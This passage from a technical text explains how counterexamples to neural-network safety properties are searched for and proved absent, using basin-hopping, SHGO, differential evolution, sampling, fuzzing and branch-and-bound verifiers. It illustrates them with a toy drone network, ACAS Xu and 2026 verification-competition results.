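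This run was lucky. If the search clips jumps to the square, the first hop from (0.775, 0.975) has only a 28 per cent chance of landing where x1 > x2, while a fresh random start has a 50 per cent chance. Basin-hopping is therefore worse than random restarts here. The documentation of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, recommends basin-hopping for "funnel-like, but rugged" functions, which have many small dips on a broad slope towards the lowest point. In such a function, a good minimum is likely to have a better one nearby. The toy function has no funnel, and finding its minimum at 0.65 does not help locate the unsafe corner at (1, 0).

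### Settings and how they fail

SciPy's default *step size* is 0.5. With a step size of 0.05, the toy search would need at least three hops to get from (0.775, 0.975) to the half of the square where local search succeeds. With a very large step size, the new point hardly depends on the old one, and the method turns into random restarts.

The default also applies the same step size to every input. For ACAS Xu property 2 in its original units, a step of 0.5 is about a ten-thousandth of the range of distances but a twelfth of the range of each angle. The jumps would explore the angles and leave the distance almost unchanged, so the tester should rescale the inputs first. Every 50 hops, SciPy multiplies or divides the step size by 0.9 to bring the share of accepted hops closer to a half, but it applies the same factor to every input, and the default run of 100 hops allows two adjustments at most.

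The SciPy documentation recommends a *temperature* T comparable to the difference in f between local minima. In the toy network, neighbouring levels are 0.75 apart, so the default of 1 is reasonable. At a temperature of 0.01, the search would practically never accept a worse minimum. At 100, it would accept nearly any minimum and move around at random. The right temperature depends on the units of the output, because multiplying f by 1,000 has the same effect as dividing T by 1,000. The choice makes little difference in the toy network, because the next hop has a 24 per cent chance of success from the flat point (0.3, 0.6), only slightly less than from the minimum at 0.65.

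The search also needs a stopping rule. It can stop after a fixed number of hops or when the best value has not improved for some time. *Constrained curve fitting for semi-parametric models with radial basis function networks* uses the second rule, which saves time on easy problems. However, a long run without improvement may only mean that the remaining basins are hard to reach.

Basin-hopping has missed solutions in practice. XSat, a solver for formulas about floating-point arithmetic, turns each formula into a function and minimises it by basin-hopping. *Scalable Floating-Point Satisfiability via Staged Optimization* (2026) reports that XSat has labelled satisfiable formulas unsatisfiable because the search got stuck before reaching the global minimum. A related solver, Grater, avoids this mistake but often times out, including on formulas later found to have solutions. The objective functions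 for these formulas have plateaus and local minima, as those for neural networks do.

### SHGO

*Simplicial homology global optimisation* (SHGO) samples points across the region before it runs any local search. It computes f at each point and connects neighbouring points into a mesh of simplices, which are triangles or their equivalents in higher dimensions. It then starts a local search from each point where f is lower than at all neighbouring points. To estimate how many separate minima the samples have revealed, SHGO applies homology, a branch of mathematics that counts features of a shape such as its holes, to the mesh. When this number stops rising, further sampling is less likely to help.

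Suppose SHGO samples five points in the toy square:

| Point | f |
|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.25) | 1.4 |
| (0.75, 0.25) | 0.4 |
| (0.25, 0.75) | 1.4 |
| (0.75, 0.75) | 0.9 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.4 |

If the mesh connects each outer point to the centre and to the outer points beside it, only (0.75, 0.25) has a lower value than all its neighbours. SHGO therefore runs one local search from that point and none in the two traps. The search reaches the counterexample at (0.875, 0.125).

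SHGO's mesh does not capture a small dip that lies between sample points. *DeepOpt* (Bauer-Marquart, Leue and Schilling, 2021) describes a falsifier that uses SHGO, and cites a guarantee that SHGO finds the global minimum of any differentiable function. That guarantee does not cover ReLU networks, which are not differentiable everywhere, and in any case no fixed number of samples can rule out a narrow dip. The paper also observes that SHGO tends to overlook a global minimum close to a local maximum.

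To address this, DeepOpt runs SHGO in up to four rounds. The first covers the whole box, and the next two search smaller boxes around the function's peaks. Before the last round, DeepOpt halves every side of each remaining box. As printed, the algorithm replaces each box with the smaller one around its peak, so the later rounds would never return to the rest of the region. Halving every side also splits each box into 2^n boxes for n inputs, which is 32 for ACAS Xu but about 10^236 for a handwritten digit of 784 pixels. The designers note that any other way of dividing the box would also be valid.

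DeepOpt starts from 100 points spread evenly by a Sobol sequence and searches locally with COBYLA, which doesn't use gradients. To save time, its designers replace f with max(f, −0.001), which is flat once the rule is clearly broken, so the search can stop there instead of continuing towards a worse violation. They dropped this early stopping when they developed SpecRepair, because more severe counterexamples led to more successful repairs.

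### Differential evolution

*Differential evolution* keeps a population of candidate inputs and combines them to produce new ones. To replace a candidate x, it picks three others, a, b and c, and computes

v = a + F · (b − c),

where F is a constant, often between 0.5 and 1. It then builds a trial input by taking some values from v and the rest from x. If the trial has a lower f than x, it takes x's place. The method repeats this for every candidate, generation after generation, and needs no slopes.

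In the toy network, let x = (0.2, 0.6), where the gradient is zero. Take a = (0.6, 0.3), b = (0.9, 0.4), c = (0.5, 0.6) and F = 0.8. Then

v = (0.6, 0.3) + 0.8 · (0.4, −0.2) = (0.92, 0.14).

At this point the steering is 1.72 and the risk is 0.06, so f = −0.04 and v is a counterexample, unlike all four original candidates.

In differential evolution, the size of the change to each input depends on how far apart the candidates are in that input. If the candidates differ by thousands of feet in distance and by a radian or two in angle, the changes have roughly those sizes too. Differential evolution therefore avoids the scaling problem of basin-hopping's default step. But the changes shrink as the candidates come together, so if the whole population gathers around a poor minimum, the search can no longer leave it. A larger population delays this but requires more runs of the network per generation.

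### Comparing the three optimisers

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared basin-hopping, SHGO and differential evolution before choosing an optimiser for SpecRepair. They ran all three on property 2 with all 45 ACAS Xu networks and recorded the runtime, the number of function evaluations, and the value of f at the counterexample. A lower value means a more severe violation.

Differential evolution was the fastest, but they chose SHGO because it found the most severe violations and needed few evaluations. They wanted severe counterexamples for repair, and they add that needing few evaluations makes SHGO suitable for networks to which a tester has limited access.

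The best optimiser may be different for other tasks. ACAS Xu networks are small and run so quickly that the optimiser's own calculations, such as building SHGO's mesh, can account for much of the runtime. On a larger network, the number of evaluations would matter more. Property 2 is also an easy test, because almost every network to which it applies violates it. The comparison measures how quickly the optimisers find common counterexamples and how severe those are, but provides little evidence about which optimiser would find a rare one.

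Results from other fields don't rank the optimisers consistently either. DeepOpt's designers cite experiments in which SHGO beat both basin-hopping and differential evolution. *Constrained curve fitting for semi-parametric models with radial basis function networks* reports that basin-hopping "vastly outperforms" simulated annealing and evolutionary methods at fitting a network's parameters, but gives no figures. Trying more than one optimiser is therefore worthwhile when there is enough compute.

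### Which optimiser does DL2 use?

Published descriptions of DL2, the system that turns logical queries into losses, differ on which optimiser it uses. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues write that DL2 sends its queries to a basin-hopping optimiser. Fischer and colleagues, who built DL2, don't mention basin-hopping in their paper. They write that DL2 minimises the loss with L-BFGS-B, a gradient method. If it finds no solution within a certain time, it restarts from values drawn by *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a family of methods in which each random point depends on the one before.

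Both descriptions could be right, because SciPy's basin-hopping can use L-BFGS-B for its local search, and the Metropolis rule is a standard form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. DL2 is effectively basin-hopping if it starts its random moves from the minimum that L-BFGS-B has just found. If it ignores that minimum, it is closer to a local search with random restarts. Fischer and colleagues don't specify which it does.

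The distinction affects how to interpret comparisons between the tools. In the toy network, restarting from a uniform random point succeeds more often than hopping from the local minimum. On a function with a funnel, hopping could succeed more often.

### Sampling directed by the property

Unlike uniform sampling, the method in *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (Das, Mohalik and colleagues, 2021) uses the results of earlier samples to shrink the box from which it draws the next ones.

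Their algorithm first chooses an output to maximise or minimise. If the rule requires y1 ≤ y2, for example, it can search for inputs with a high y1. For ACAS Xu property 2, which requires y1 to be no higher than at least one other score, it maximises y1. This objective is simpler but less informative than the satisfaction function. Suppose one input gives a y1 of 10 and a highest other score of 11, while another gives 14 and 20. The first is much closer to breaking the property, but the algorithm ranks the second higher. Such misranking can slow the search, but it can't produce a false counterexample because the algorithm still checks the whole rule on every sample.

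Each round then works as follows:

1. Draw a fixed number of inputs uniformly from the current box and run the network on each. Stop if any of them breaks the rule.
2. Add the best input from earlier rounds, and divide the samples into a few good ones and the rest, according to the chosen output.
3. Pick one good sample and one input variable at random.
4. Move the limits of the box for that variable to a random position between the good sample and the bad ones, so that the good sample stays inside.
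5. Repeat with the smaller box, until time runs out or every side is shorter than a set length.

The method for shrinking the box is called RACOS, for "randomised coordinate shrinking".

For the toy rule, the algorithm can maximise the steering y1. Suppose it draws (0.2, 0.6), (0.5, 0.7), (0.7, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.4), where the steering is 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.1. The last sample has the highest steering and the lowest x2. If the algorithm chooses to restrict x2, it can lower the upper limit of x2 to 0.5, which excludes the other three samples. This increases the unsafe patch's share of the box from 3.6 to 7 per cent. If a later round raises the lower limit of x1 to 0.6, the share increases to 18 per cent.

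The same procedure can also exclude every counterexample from the search box. Suppose the good sample is (0.6, 0.05), with steering of 1.2, and a bad one is (0.8, 0.5), with steering of 1.0. If the algorithm picks x1, it may set its upper limit to 0.65, but every unsafe input has an x1 above 0.7. The box never grows again in the algorithm as Das and colleagues print it, so this run can't succeed and the tester has to restart it. They state that the method is sound but incomplete.

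The flat regions and local minima in the toy network are better reasons to avoid gradients than the two Das and colleagues give, which are that a network's derivatives are complex and that ReLUs don't have a derivative everywhere. Those two reasons are not very convincing for an ordinary network, since backpropagation computes the derivatives efficiently and a search rarely lands exactly on a point where a ReLU has none. On ACAS Xu, their algorithm detected every violation that the verifiers in their comparison had found.

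Sampling tools are still in use, and one of them, SobolBox, entered the 2026 verification competition.

### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Software testers use *coverage-guided fuzzing* to find bugs in ordinary programs. The fuzzer keeps a collection of inputs, alters one of them at random and runs the program. If the altered input makes the program execute code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer adds it to the collection so that later changes can build on it.

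A property can be turned into a target for such a tool. Liew, Cadar and colleagues do this for formulas about computer arithmetic by writing a program in which an input can reach a certain location only if it satisfies the formula. For the toy drone, the program could first test whether y2 ≤ 0.1 and then whether y1 > 1.5. An input that passes the first test reaches new code, so the fuzzer keeps it even if the steering is too low to pass the second.

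Ordinary fuzzers use code coverage to guide their search, but coverage barely changes when testing a neural network because nearly every input runs the same multiplications and additions. TensorFuzz, which Augustus Odena, Catherine Olsson and colleagues presented in 2018, instead measures coverage by the values of the network's neurons. It keeps an altered input if these values are far enough from those of every input already in the collection. A separate test checks each input for the error the user wants to find. The developers used TensorFuzz to find inputs that caused numerical errors in a digit classifier. They also used it to find violations of a differential property, namely inputs on which a network disagreed with a lower-precision copy of itself.

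A fuzzer can find new neuron values without getting closer to a violation. The toy network has four combinations of ReLUs on and off, and a fuzzer could cover them all with four inputs. Most of the unsafe patch lies in the quarter of the square where h1 is on and h2 is off, but only 9 per cent of that quarter is unsafe, so those four inputs would probably miss the patch. Fuzzing is more useful for errors that appear abruptly, such as crashes, because an objective function then has no slope to follow.

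### When gradients are unavailable

Sometimes a tester has no gradients. A remote service may return a network's outputs but not its weights, or the output may pass through a lookup table, a rounding step or a simulator before the tester can check the rule. SHGO, differential evolution and directed sampling work in these cases, as does basin-hopping with a gradient-free local search such as COBYLA. The tester could also train a substitute network and attack that with gradients, but must then check every result on the real system.

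When gradients are available, a search that doesn't use them can need many more evaluations. *Neural Operator-enabled Topology-informed Evolutionary Strategy for PDE-Constrained Optimization* (2026) compares an evolutionary search with L-BFGS, a gradient method, on the design of a load-bearing beam, using the same neural network to predict how a design behaves. The two methods found similar designs of equal quality, but L-BFGS needed about a tenth as many evaluations. The comparison covers a single engineering problem and not a search for violations, so the ratio may be quite different elsewhere.

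The amount of computation also rises with the number of inputs. Estimating the slopes from outputs instead of by backpropagation takes one run of the network plus one more for each input, or 6 runs for ACAS Xu and 40,001 for one of DroNet's camera images.

Random sampling can be affected even more. The toy network's unsafe patch has the same area as a square with sides 19 per cent of the full range. If a counterexample required each of five inputs to lie in an interval covering 19 per cent of its range, sampling would need about 4,000 draws on average. With ten inputs, it would need about 16 million. The number of draws depends on how many inputs must fall in their intervals at once, so uniform sampling doesn't need more draws when an added input has no effect on the violation.

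Random images also closely resemble each other. If a tester draws each of 40,000 pixels uniformly between 0 and 1, the average brightness is almost always within 0.005 of one half. The samples all look like grey static, and practically none is as dark as a night scene or as bright as a snowy road. In theory, uniform sampling covers the whole box, but in practice it almost never produces an image that a camera would record.

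Gradient searches handle large numbers of inputs better because each step can improve all of them. Fischer and colleagues used DL2 to find a list of numbers whose sum was between 1,000 and 1,001, and it succeeded even with about four million numbers. The search time stayed constant up to 8,192 numbers and then grew linearly with the length of the list. The task is easy because changing a single number would be enough, but it shows that a gradient search can succeed with a large number of inputs.

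Global optimisers can also work on inputs with many dimensions. SpecRepair's searches on handwritten digits, with 784 inputs, typically took less time in total than its searches on ACAS Xu, with five inputs. The digit searches covered only a small box around an image, whereas the ACAS Xu searches covered wide ranges of distance, speed and heading. The difficulty of a search also depends on the size of the region and how common counterexamples are within it.

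## What an empty search shows, and how search is joined to proof

A search that finds no counterexample shows only that the inputs it tried are safe. Boetius and colleagues express this with bounds. Let f* be the lowest value of the satisfaction function f in the input region, so that the property holds exactly when f* is zero or more. The lowest value the search finds is an upper bound on f*. If that bound is negative, the network violates the property, but if it is zero or more, f* could still be negative. A verifier computes a lower bound on f*, which proves the property if it is zero or more.

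### Violated, proved or undecided

The toy drone network's steering output is y1 = 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.1. If the rule is that y1 must not exceed a limit T, then f = T − y1. Suppose the best input from a short search is (0.9, 0), where y1 = 1.9, and a verifier proves only the crude bound y1 ≤ 3.1. Then f* lies between T − 3.1 and T − 1.9.

| Limit T | Lower bound on f* | Upper bound on f* | Verdict | True f* |
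|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −1.6 | −0.4 | violated | −0.6 |
| 3.5 | 0.4 | 1.6 | proved | 1.4 |
| 2.5 | −0.6 | 0.6 | undecided | 0.4 |
| 2.0 | −1.1 | 0.1 | undecided | −0.1 |

In both of the last two rows, the search found no counterexample and the proof failed. Yet the network obeys the limit of 2.5 and breaks the limit of 2.0, since the steering reaches 2.1 at the corner (1, 0). Only a better search or a tighter bound can distinguish the two cases.

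Uniform random sampling supports a weaker claim. If 300 draws contain no violation, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that counterexamples fill less than about 1 per cent of the region. With a limit of 2.0 they fill 0.19 per cent of the square, so 300 draws would miss them more often than not, and the claim would be true even though the network breaks the rule. A gradient search that finds nothing doesn't support this claim, because its inputs are not a random sample.

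A finite set of samples can prove a property if there is a limit on how fast the output changes. In the toy network, moving both inputs by at most d changes the steering output y1 by at most 4d. A grid of 6 by 6 points, spaced 0.2 apart, puts every input within 0.1 of a grid point in each coordinate. The highest steering value on the grid is 2.1, so the steering can't exceed 2.5 anywhere. With five inputs, the same spacing would require 7,776 points, and a camera image would require too many to check.

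### Why exact verification is hard

Once it is fixed which ReLUs are on and which are off, the network becomes a linear function, and standard methods find its lowest and highest values quickly. An exact verifier could therefore check every on-off pattern, but an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and so about 2·10^90 patterns. Most of these never occur, and good verifiers rule out huge numbers of them at once. Still, a method that is fast on every network is unlikely to exist, because Katz and colleagues proved in the Reluplex paper that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is *NP-complete*.

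A problem is in NP if a proposed solution, such as a counterexample, is quick to check. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP also translates into it. To show this, it's enough to translate one known NP-complete problem, such as 3-SAT, into it. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses like "a or b or not c" with "and", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause.

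A network with a single hidden layer can encode such a formula. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "a or b or not c" becomes the hidden value ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds. The output y1 is 1 minus the sum of these values, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds.

The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, and setting every variable to one half satisfies all the clauses. A second output, y2, excludes such answers. It is the sum of min(x, 1 − x) over the variables, which ReLUs can compute, and it is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. An input with y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0 is therefore a solution of the formula. A fast method for finding counterexamples in every ReLU network would quickly solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

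The annual verification competition uses this translation as a test. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 round included 100 random formulas turned into networks, half with solutions and half without, so the organisers knew every right answer in advance. Four tools answered all 100 correctly. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and these networks, with at most 100 inputs, were easy enough for the best tools to solve.

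### Branch and bound

Leading verifiers use *branch and bound*. They compute a bound for the whole region, and if that bound is too loose to decide the property, they split the problem into smaller cases and bound each one.

The 3.1 bound treats the two ReLUs as unrelated, although both depend on the same inputs. A better method keeps track of those inputs. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, the straight line that joins its two end values. Replacing both ReLUs by their lines gives

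y1 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1) + (x1 + x2)/2 + 0.1 = 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 1.1.

The right-hand side is largest at (1, 0), where it is 2.6. This is better than 3.1 but still doesn't prove the limit of 2.5, so the verifier branches. It can split on the state of a neuron, here h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1):

- If h2 is off, it contributes nothing, and y1 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1) + 0.1, which is at most 2.1.
- If h2 is on, it equals x1 + x2 − 1 exactly, and y1 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1) + (x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.1 = 2·x1 + 0.1, which is also at most 2.1.

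Both cases are below 2.5, so the limit holds everywhere. One split has brought the bound down to the true maximum.

The verifier can also split the input region. With the cruder method, which bounds each ReLU separately, it needs three cuts to prove the limit of 2.5. It first cuts at x1 = 0.5, and the half with x1 ≤ 0.5 has a bound of 1.6. It then cuts the other half at x2 = 0.5. The part with x2 ≥ 0.5 has a bound of 2.1, but the rest has a bound of 2.6, so the verifier cuts that part again at x2 = 0.25, which lowers its bound to 2.35.

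Input splitting may never finish if the limit equals the true maximum. The crude bound on a box at the corner (1, 0) is 2.1 plus the length of the box's side, so it always exceeds 2.1, however small the box. Neuron splitting always ends, because a network has a finite number of on-off patterns, but it may take far longer than any time limit allows. The better choice depends on the network. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, splits the inputs of small networks and the neurons of large ones.

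### Attacks between the splits

A verifier that only computes bounds wastes effort on a property that fails, since no amount of splitting will prove it. The usual remedy is to attack first. Charon, which Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, developed for label robustness, goes further and repeats the attack after every split:

1. Search the region by gradients for the input where the correct label's lead over its best rival is smallest. If the lead is zero or less, report a counterexample.
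2. Otherwise, try to prove the property for the whole region with approximate bounds.
3. If the proof fails, divide the region in two and start again at step 1 on each part, stopping as soon as one contains a counterexample.

The same loop works for the toy rule with a limit of 2.0. Suppose each search starts at the centre of its region. At (0.5, 0.5) the input to both ReLUs is zero, where standard software sets their slope to zero, so the first search can't move. The bound of 2.6 is above the limit, so the verifier can't prove the rule and splits the square at x1 = 0.5. The left half is safe because its bound is 1.6. In the right half, the search starts at (0.75, 0.5), where both ReLUs are on and the slopes of y1 are 3 for x1 and −1 for x2. A signed step of 0.5, clipped to the region, leads to (1, 0), where y1 exceeds the limit.

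The cut made both the proof and the attack succeed. Anderson and colleagues expect this in general, because a smaller region makes an optimiser more likely to reach a counterexample if there is one and reduces the error in the bounds.

Charon also uses failed searches. It passes the best input found to a *policy*, a rule tuned beforehand on sample problems, which decides where to cut the input region and how to represent the possible outputs. Boxes are quick to compute but loose. Zonotopes, which are symmetric flat-sided shapes, are tighter, and a set of several zonotopes is tighter still. In one of Anderson and colleagues' examples, a single zonotope contains the output (1.2, 1.2), a tie that would break the property, though no input produces it. Two separate zonotopes exclude this point, and the proof succeeds.

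In tests on hundreds of robustness properties, Charon solved 2.6 times as many problems as ReluVal, an earlier verifier, and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex. Charon's proofs are sound, but it guarantees only that a reported counterexample is within a margin δ of being a real one. Such a margin lets a method that splits inputs stop in borderline cases like the limit of 2.1, but the user has to run the network on every reported counterexample to check whether it is real.

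### Alpha-beta-CROWN

Alpha-beta-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, won both tracks of the 2026 competition. It bounds ReLUs with straight lines, as in the calculation that gave 2.6, and runs on graphics processors, which can handle many branches at once. Alpha and beta are two kinds of number that it adjusts to tighten the bounds.

Alpha is the slope of a line that bounds a ReLU from below. For every α between 0 and 1, ReLU(z) is at least α·z. A slope near 1 suits a neuron that is mostly on, and a slope near 0 suits one that is mostly off. Alpha-beta-CROWN tunes these slopes across the network by gradient ascent, the same kind of procedure an attack uses on the input.

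Beta adds a branch's constraints to the bound. Where h2 is off, 1 − x1 − x2 is never negative, so adding β times this amount to an upper bound keeps the bound valid for any β ≥ 0. Suppose the bound is x1 + x2 + 0.1. Over the whole square it can reach 2.1, but with β = 1 it becomes the constant 1.1. The tool also adds constraints called cutting planes, which rule out impossible combinations of neuron states, and it can use an exact solver for small networks.

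Alpha-beta-CROWN tries a gradient attack before it starts to branch, and it answered most of the violated ACAS Xu queries in about a third of a second. NNV tests a fixed number of samples before attempting a proof, while Agate runs an attack and a proof in parallel. ACT draws on methods that explore the most promising branches of the proof first, so that a counterexample turns up early if there is one.

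### How much plain search misses

The 2026 competition results give a rough indication of how much an empty search shows. Eleven teams took part, up from the eight that Kaulen and colleagues report for 2025. The tools showed that at least 1,184 of the 3,373 queries in the regular track were violated. Alpha-beta-CROWN found 1,182 of these violations and proved another 1,982 properties. It had no accepted answer on the remaining 209 queries.

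SuperSimple, the deliberately basic entrant, searches for counterexamples using only projected gradient descent (PGD). It found 1,007, or 85 per cent of the known violations. Much of that total comes from one large set about sentence classifiers, where it found all 662. The table covers the sets with known violations in which SuperSimple returned any answers, except one mixed set where both tools found all 24.

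| Sets | Known violations | Found by SuperSimple | Found by alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label robustness (7 sets) | 910 | 904 | 908 |
| General properties (5 sets) | 110 | 79 | 110 |
| SoundnessBench | 45 | 0 | 45 |

Plain PGD missed fewer than 1 per cent of the known violations of ordinary label robustness, but 28 per cent of those of the general properties, including 9 of the 47 in ACAS Xu and all 6 in the electricity-grid networks. It found none in SoundnessBench, whose designers deliberately made the counterexamples hard for PGD to find. An empty PGD search is therefore much better evidence that a label property holds than that a general one does, at least on networks like these.

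Both figures are biased in the search's favor, because a violation counts as known only if some tool found it. Alpha-beta-CROWN left 200 of the 2,305 label queries without an accepted answer, and some of those may have undiscovered counterexamples. The electricity-grid set is also hard for PGD by design, because its proposers chose limits that a simple PGD search could not break.

SobolBox treats an empty search as a sign that the property holds. In 204 cases where it gave this answer, no rival tool produced a valid counterexample. These include 115 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that the leading tools proved. On the networks that generate road images, however, SobolBox received penalties on 2 of the 12 violated queries. Its guesses are usually right, so they are useful for testing, but they can't replace a proof. NNV and a related tool, n2v, offer a statistical method between a guess and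 a proof, which gives a guarantee with a stated probability.

Alpha-beta-CROWN settled 814 of the 816 queries in the ten sets that go beyond labels, compared with 91 per cent of the label queries, so general properties were not harder to decide overall. This is probably because most of the networks in the ten sets have few inputs or few neurons, while the label sets include large image classifiers. The ten sets cover ACAS Xu, database lookups, aircraft maintenance, power grids, image generation, aircraft taxiing, the safety of control systems, the stability of control systems and two artificial families. In the extended track, all 50 queries on whether ACAS Xu outputs rise or fall steadily with an input were violated, and four tools found all 50 counterexamples.

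### Who is right when tools disagree

A counterexample is easy to check, while a proof usually has to be taken on trust. So when two tools disagree, the competition requires the one that reports a violation to produce an input that breaks the property. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, answered 963 of the 1,080 sentence-classification queries correctly, but 86 penalties reduced its score for the set to zero. Alpha-beta-CROWN's only penalty in the track came in SoundnessBench, which its own team had proposed. It solved more of that set than any other tool but finished behind Vibecheck.

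Vibecheck, the runner-up overall, had no penalties. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it over two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Having no penalties is a good record for code written largely by a language model, but it means only that nobody caught a wrong answer.

On a set of queries about vision transformers, a type of image classifier, ACT received full marks for reporting that all 200 properties hold, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 123. The proposers had already removed nearly every image on which PGD, with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each, could find a counterexample, and they warn that the set may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT may have proved far more than its rivals, or some of its answers may be wrong. It is impossible to tell which from the scores, because an unsound "holds" is penalized only if another tool finds a counterexample.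 One reason for caution is that ACT received penalties on seven of the eight violated queries in a different set.

Rounding causes another kind of dispute. A tool can earn points for an input that misses a violation by up to 0.0001, even when another tool earns points for a proof on the same query. This seems to have happened in the adaptive cruise control set, which has 50 queries. Alpha-beta-CROWN received points for 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while PyRAT and Vibecheck each received points for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 proofs and 17 counterexamples add up to more than 50, at least one query must have both an accepted proof and an accepted counterexample.

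Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The organisers' reference run also rounds its numbers, whereas many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, so no run on a computer can settle every borderline case. Users who need a dependable answer can avoid most of this trouble by adding a margin, such as testing the limit 1.49 when 1.5 is what matters. In the long term, the organisers aim to require a proof for each "holds" answer that a separate program could check. Researchers have begun to build verifiers that produce such proofs.

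### Rules that involve squares and curves

So far, every rule in this section compares outputs with fixed numbers or with each other. Physical laws often involve squares or trigonometric functions. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) took up such rules in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*. One of their examples is a network that predicts how a pendulum will move. A pendulum that nothing pushes can't gain energy, so the predicted state should never have more energy than the present one. For a pendulum of mass m and length L, at height h and with angular speed ω, the energy is

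E = m·g·h + ½·m·L²·ω²,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The satisfaction function is the present energy minus the predicted energy.

An attack handles this rule as easily as any other, because it needs only the function's value and gradient. A verifier, however, has to bound the square. Suppose it has bounded the predicted speed ω between 1 and 3. The straight line through the end points gives ω² ≤ 4ω − 3, so at ω = 2 the bound is 5, while the true value is 4. Splitting the range at 2 reduces the largest error from 1 to 0.25. Each further halving of the ranges divides the error by four again but doubles the number of cases.

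Qin and colleagues used approximations of this general kind, which replace a curved rule with a simpler one that is safe to use in a proof. For each network, they reported the percentage of test cases in which a gradient attack found no violation nearby and the percentage in which the verifier proved that none exists. The true percentage of safe cases lies between the two. Cases in the gap may or may not be safe, like the toy limits of 2.0 and 2.5 before any splitting. Wider neighbourhoods tend to enlarge the gap, because straight lines fit a curve less well over a longer range.

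Verifiers can now split on curved functions as well as ReLUs. Alpha-beta-CROWN does this with a method called GenBaB. The electricity-grid networks in the 2026 competition include squares, sines and cosines, which the proposers built into the networks because the older query language could not express them. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 queries in that set, with 62 proofs and 6 counterexamples.

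Another set, close to the pendulum problem, pairs a network that steers a small flying vehicle with a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like quantity that must keep falling for the vehicle to settle. Alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck each decided all 80 queries, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. No other tool proved any of them, and the next best found 9 of the counterexamples. These results are also limited, because the networks are tiny and the proposers replaced the vehicle's true equations of motion with a small ReLU network to avoid trigonometric functions.

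The gap between attack and proof now depends more on the size of the network than on the kind of property being checked. On one wide image classifier trained to make proofs easier, alpha-beta-CROWN failed to decide 14 per cent of 10,000 label properties, with up to 1,000 seconds for each. On a set of traffic-sign networks that use only the values 1 and −1 in most of their calculations, the 2026 tools found 36 counterexamples in 45 queries and proved no properties.

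## What the searches cost

A counterexample search spends most of its time running the network, so its cost is roughly

properties × disjuncts × restarts × passes per run × cost of one pass.

A forward pass computes the network's outputs for one input. A gradient takes about as long as three forward passes, because backpropagation goes back through every layer after the forward pass. Each disjunct (an alternative way to break a rule) may need its own search.

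Counting each gradient as about three forward passes, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes about four passes, including one to check the result. Projected gradient descent (PGD) with 40 steps and 20 random starts takes 800 gradients, or 2,400 passes. The attack used for the competition's vision-transformer benchmark had 1,000 restarts of 100 steps, which is about 300,000 passes for each image on which it failed.

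Whether using gradients saves computation depends on how rare the counterexamples are. In the toy drone network, a ten-step local search takes about 30 passes and finds a counterexample from about half of all starting points, so finding one takes about 60 passes on average. Random sampling takes about half as many passes with a steering limit of 1.5, but far more with a limit of 2.0.

The number of multiplications in a pass varies widely between networks. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, so a pass takes about 13,000 multiplications. A laptop can do the arithmetic for 20,000 passes in less than a second. VGG-16, an image classifier in the same competition, has 138 million weights and uses many of them repeatedly in each pass, so a pass takes at least 10,000 times as many multiplications.

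A graphics processor can search from many starting points at once, so 20 restarts may take little longer than one. Memory limits how many searches can run together. David Shriver's tool Agate, which Ladner and colleagues describe, had to process fewer inputs at a time on the competition's larger models.

### From one image to a whole domain

A label attack near a given image and a search for a general violation over a whole domain use the same formula with different numbers.

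Rewriting a rule as a label property adds little computation to each pass through the network. For DroNet's steering rule, DNNF adds two ReLUs per disjunct to a network of more than 475,000 neurons. Rules that compare two inputs need more computation because each pass has to run the network twice.

Each run may need more steps when the search region is wide. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and a step of 0.01, a label attack with a radius of 0.03 reaches the edge of its box in three steps. It needs 50 steps to reach the edge of the whole domain from the centre. A wide region is also likely to contain more flat areas and local minima, so the search needs more restarts.

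The number of disjuncts depends on the rule. A label attack on the original network needs only one search. DroNet's rule has two disjuncts, and ACAS Xu property 8 has nine if software expands it mechanically. With 20 restarts of 40 steps, property 8 would take 21,600 passes.

Searches beyond classification robustness usually involve fewer properties. Kurakin and colleagues attacked 50,000 images, which takes about 200,000 passes even with FGSM. DroNet's rule is a single property that covers every possible image, and searching it with 20 restarts of 40 steps on each of its two disjuncts takes 4,800 passes. Searching a general property can therefore take fewer passes than searching a large set of label properties, although a few dozen starting points are a sparse sample of all possible images.

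### What drives a verifier's cost

The compute a verifier uses is the number of subproblems times the compute needed to bound each one. If every split leaves both halves undecided, 20 rounds of splitting produce about a million subproblems. The number of splits depends mainly on how many neurons can switch on or off within the region.

In *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) used their verifier Neurify to check 500 label properties on each of three digit classifiers, with a limit of one hour per property. Neurify decided all 500 for the network with 48 ReLUs, but ran out of time on 35 for the one with 100 ReLUs and on 137 for the one with 1,024.

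The number of inputs affects Neurify less because it splits neurons. On a malware classifier with 545,334 inputs but only 100 ReLUs, it timed out on 21 of 500 properties. Its predecessor, ReluVal, splits the input region, and it always timed out on the digit classifiers once each pixel could change by 5 or more.

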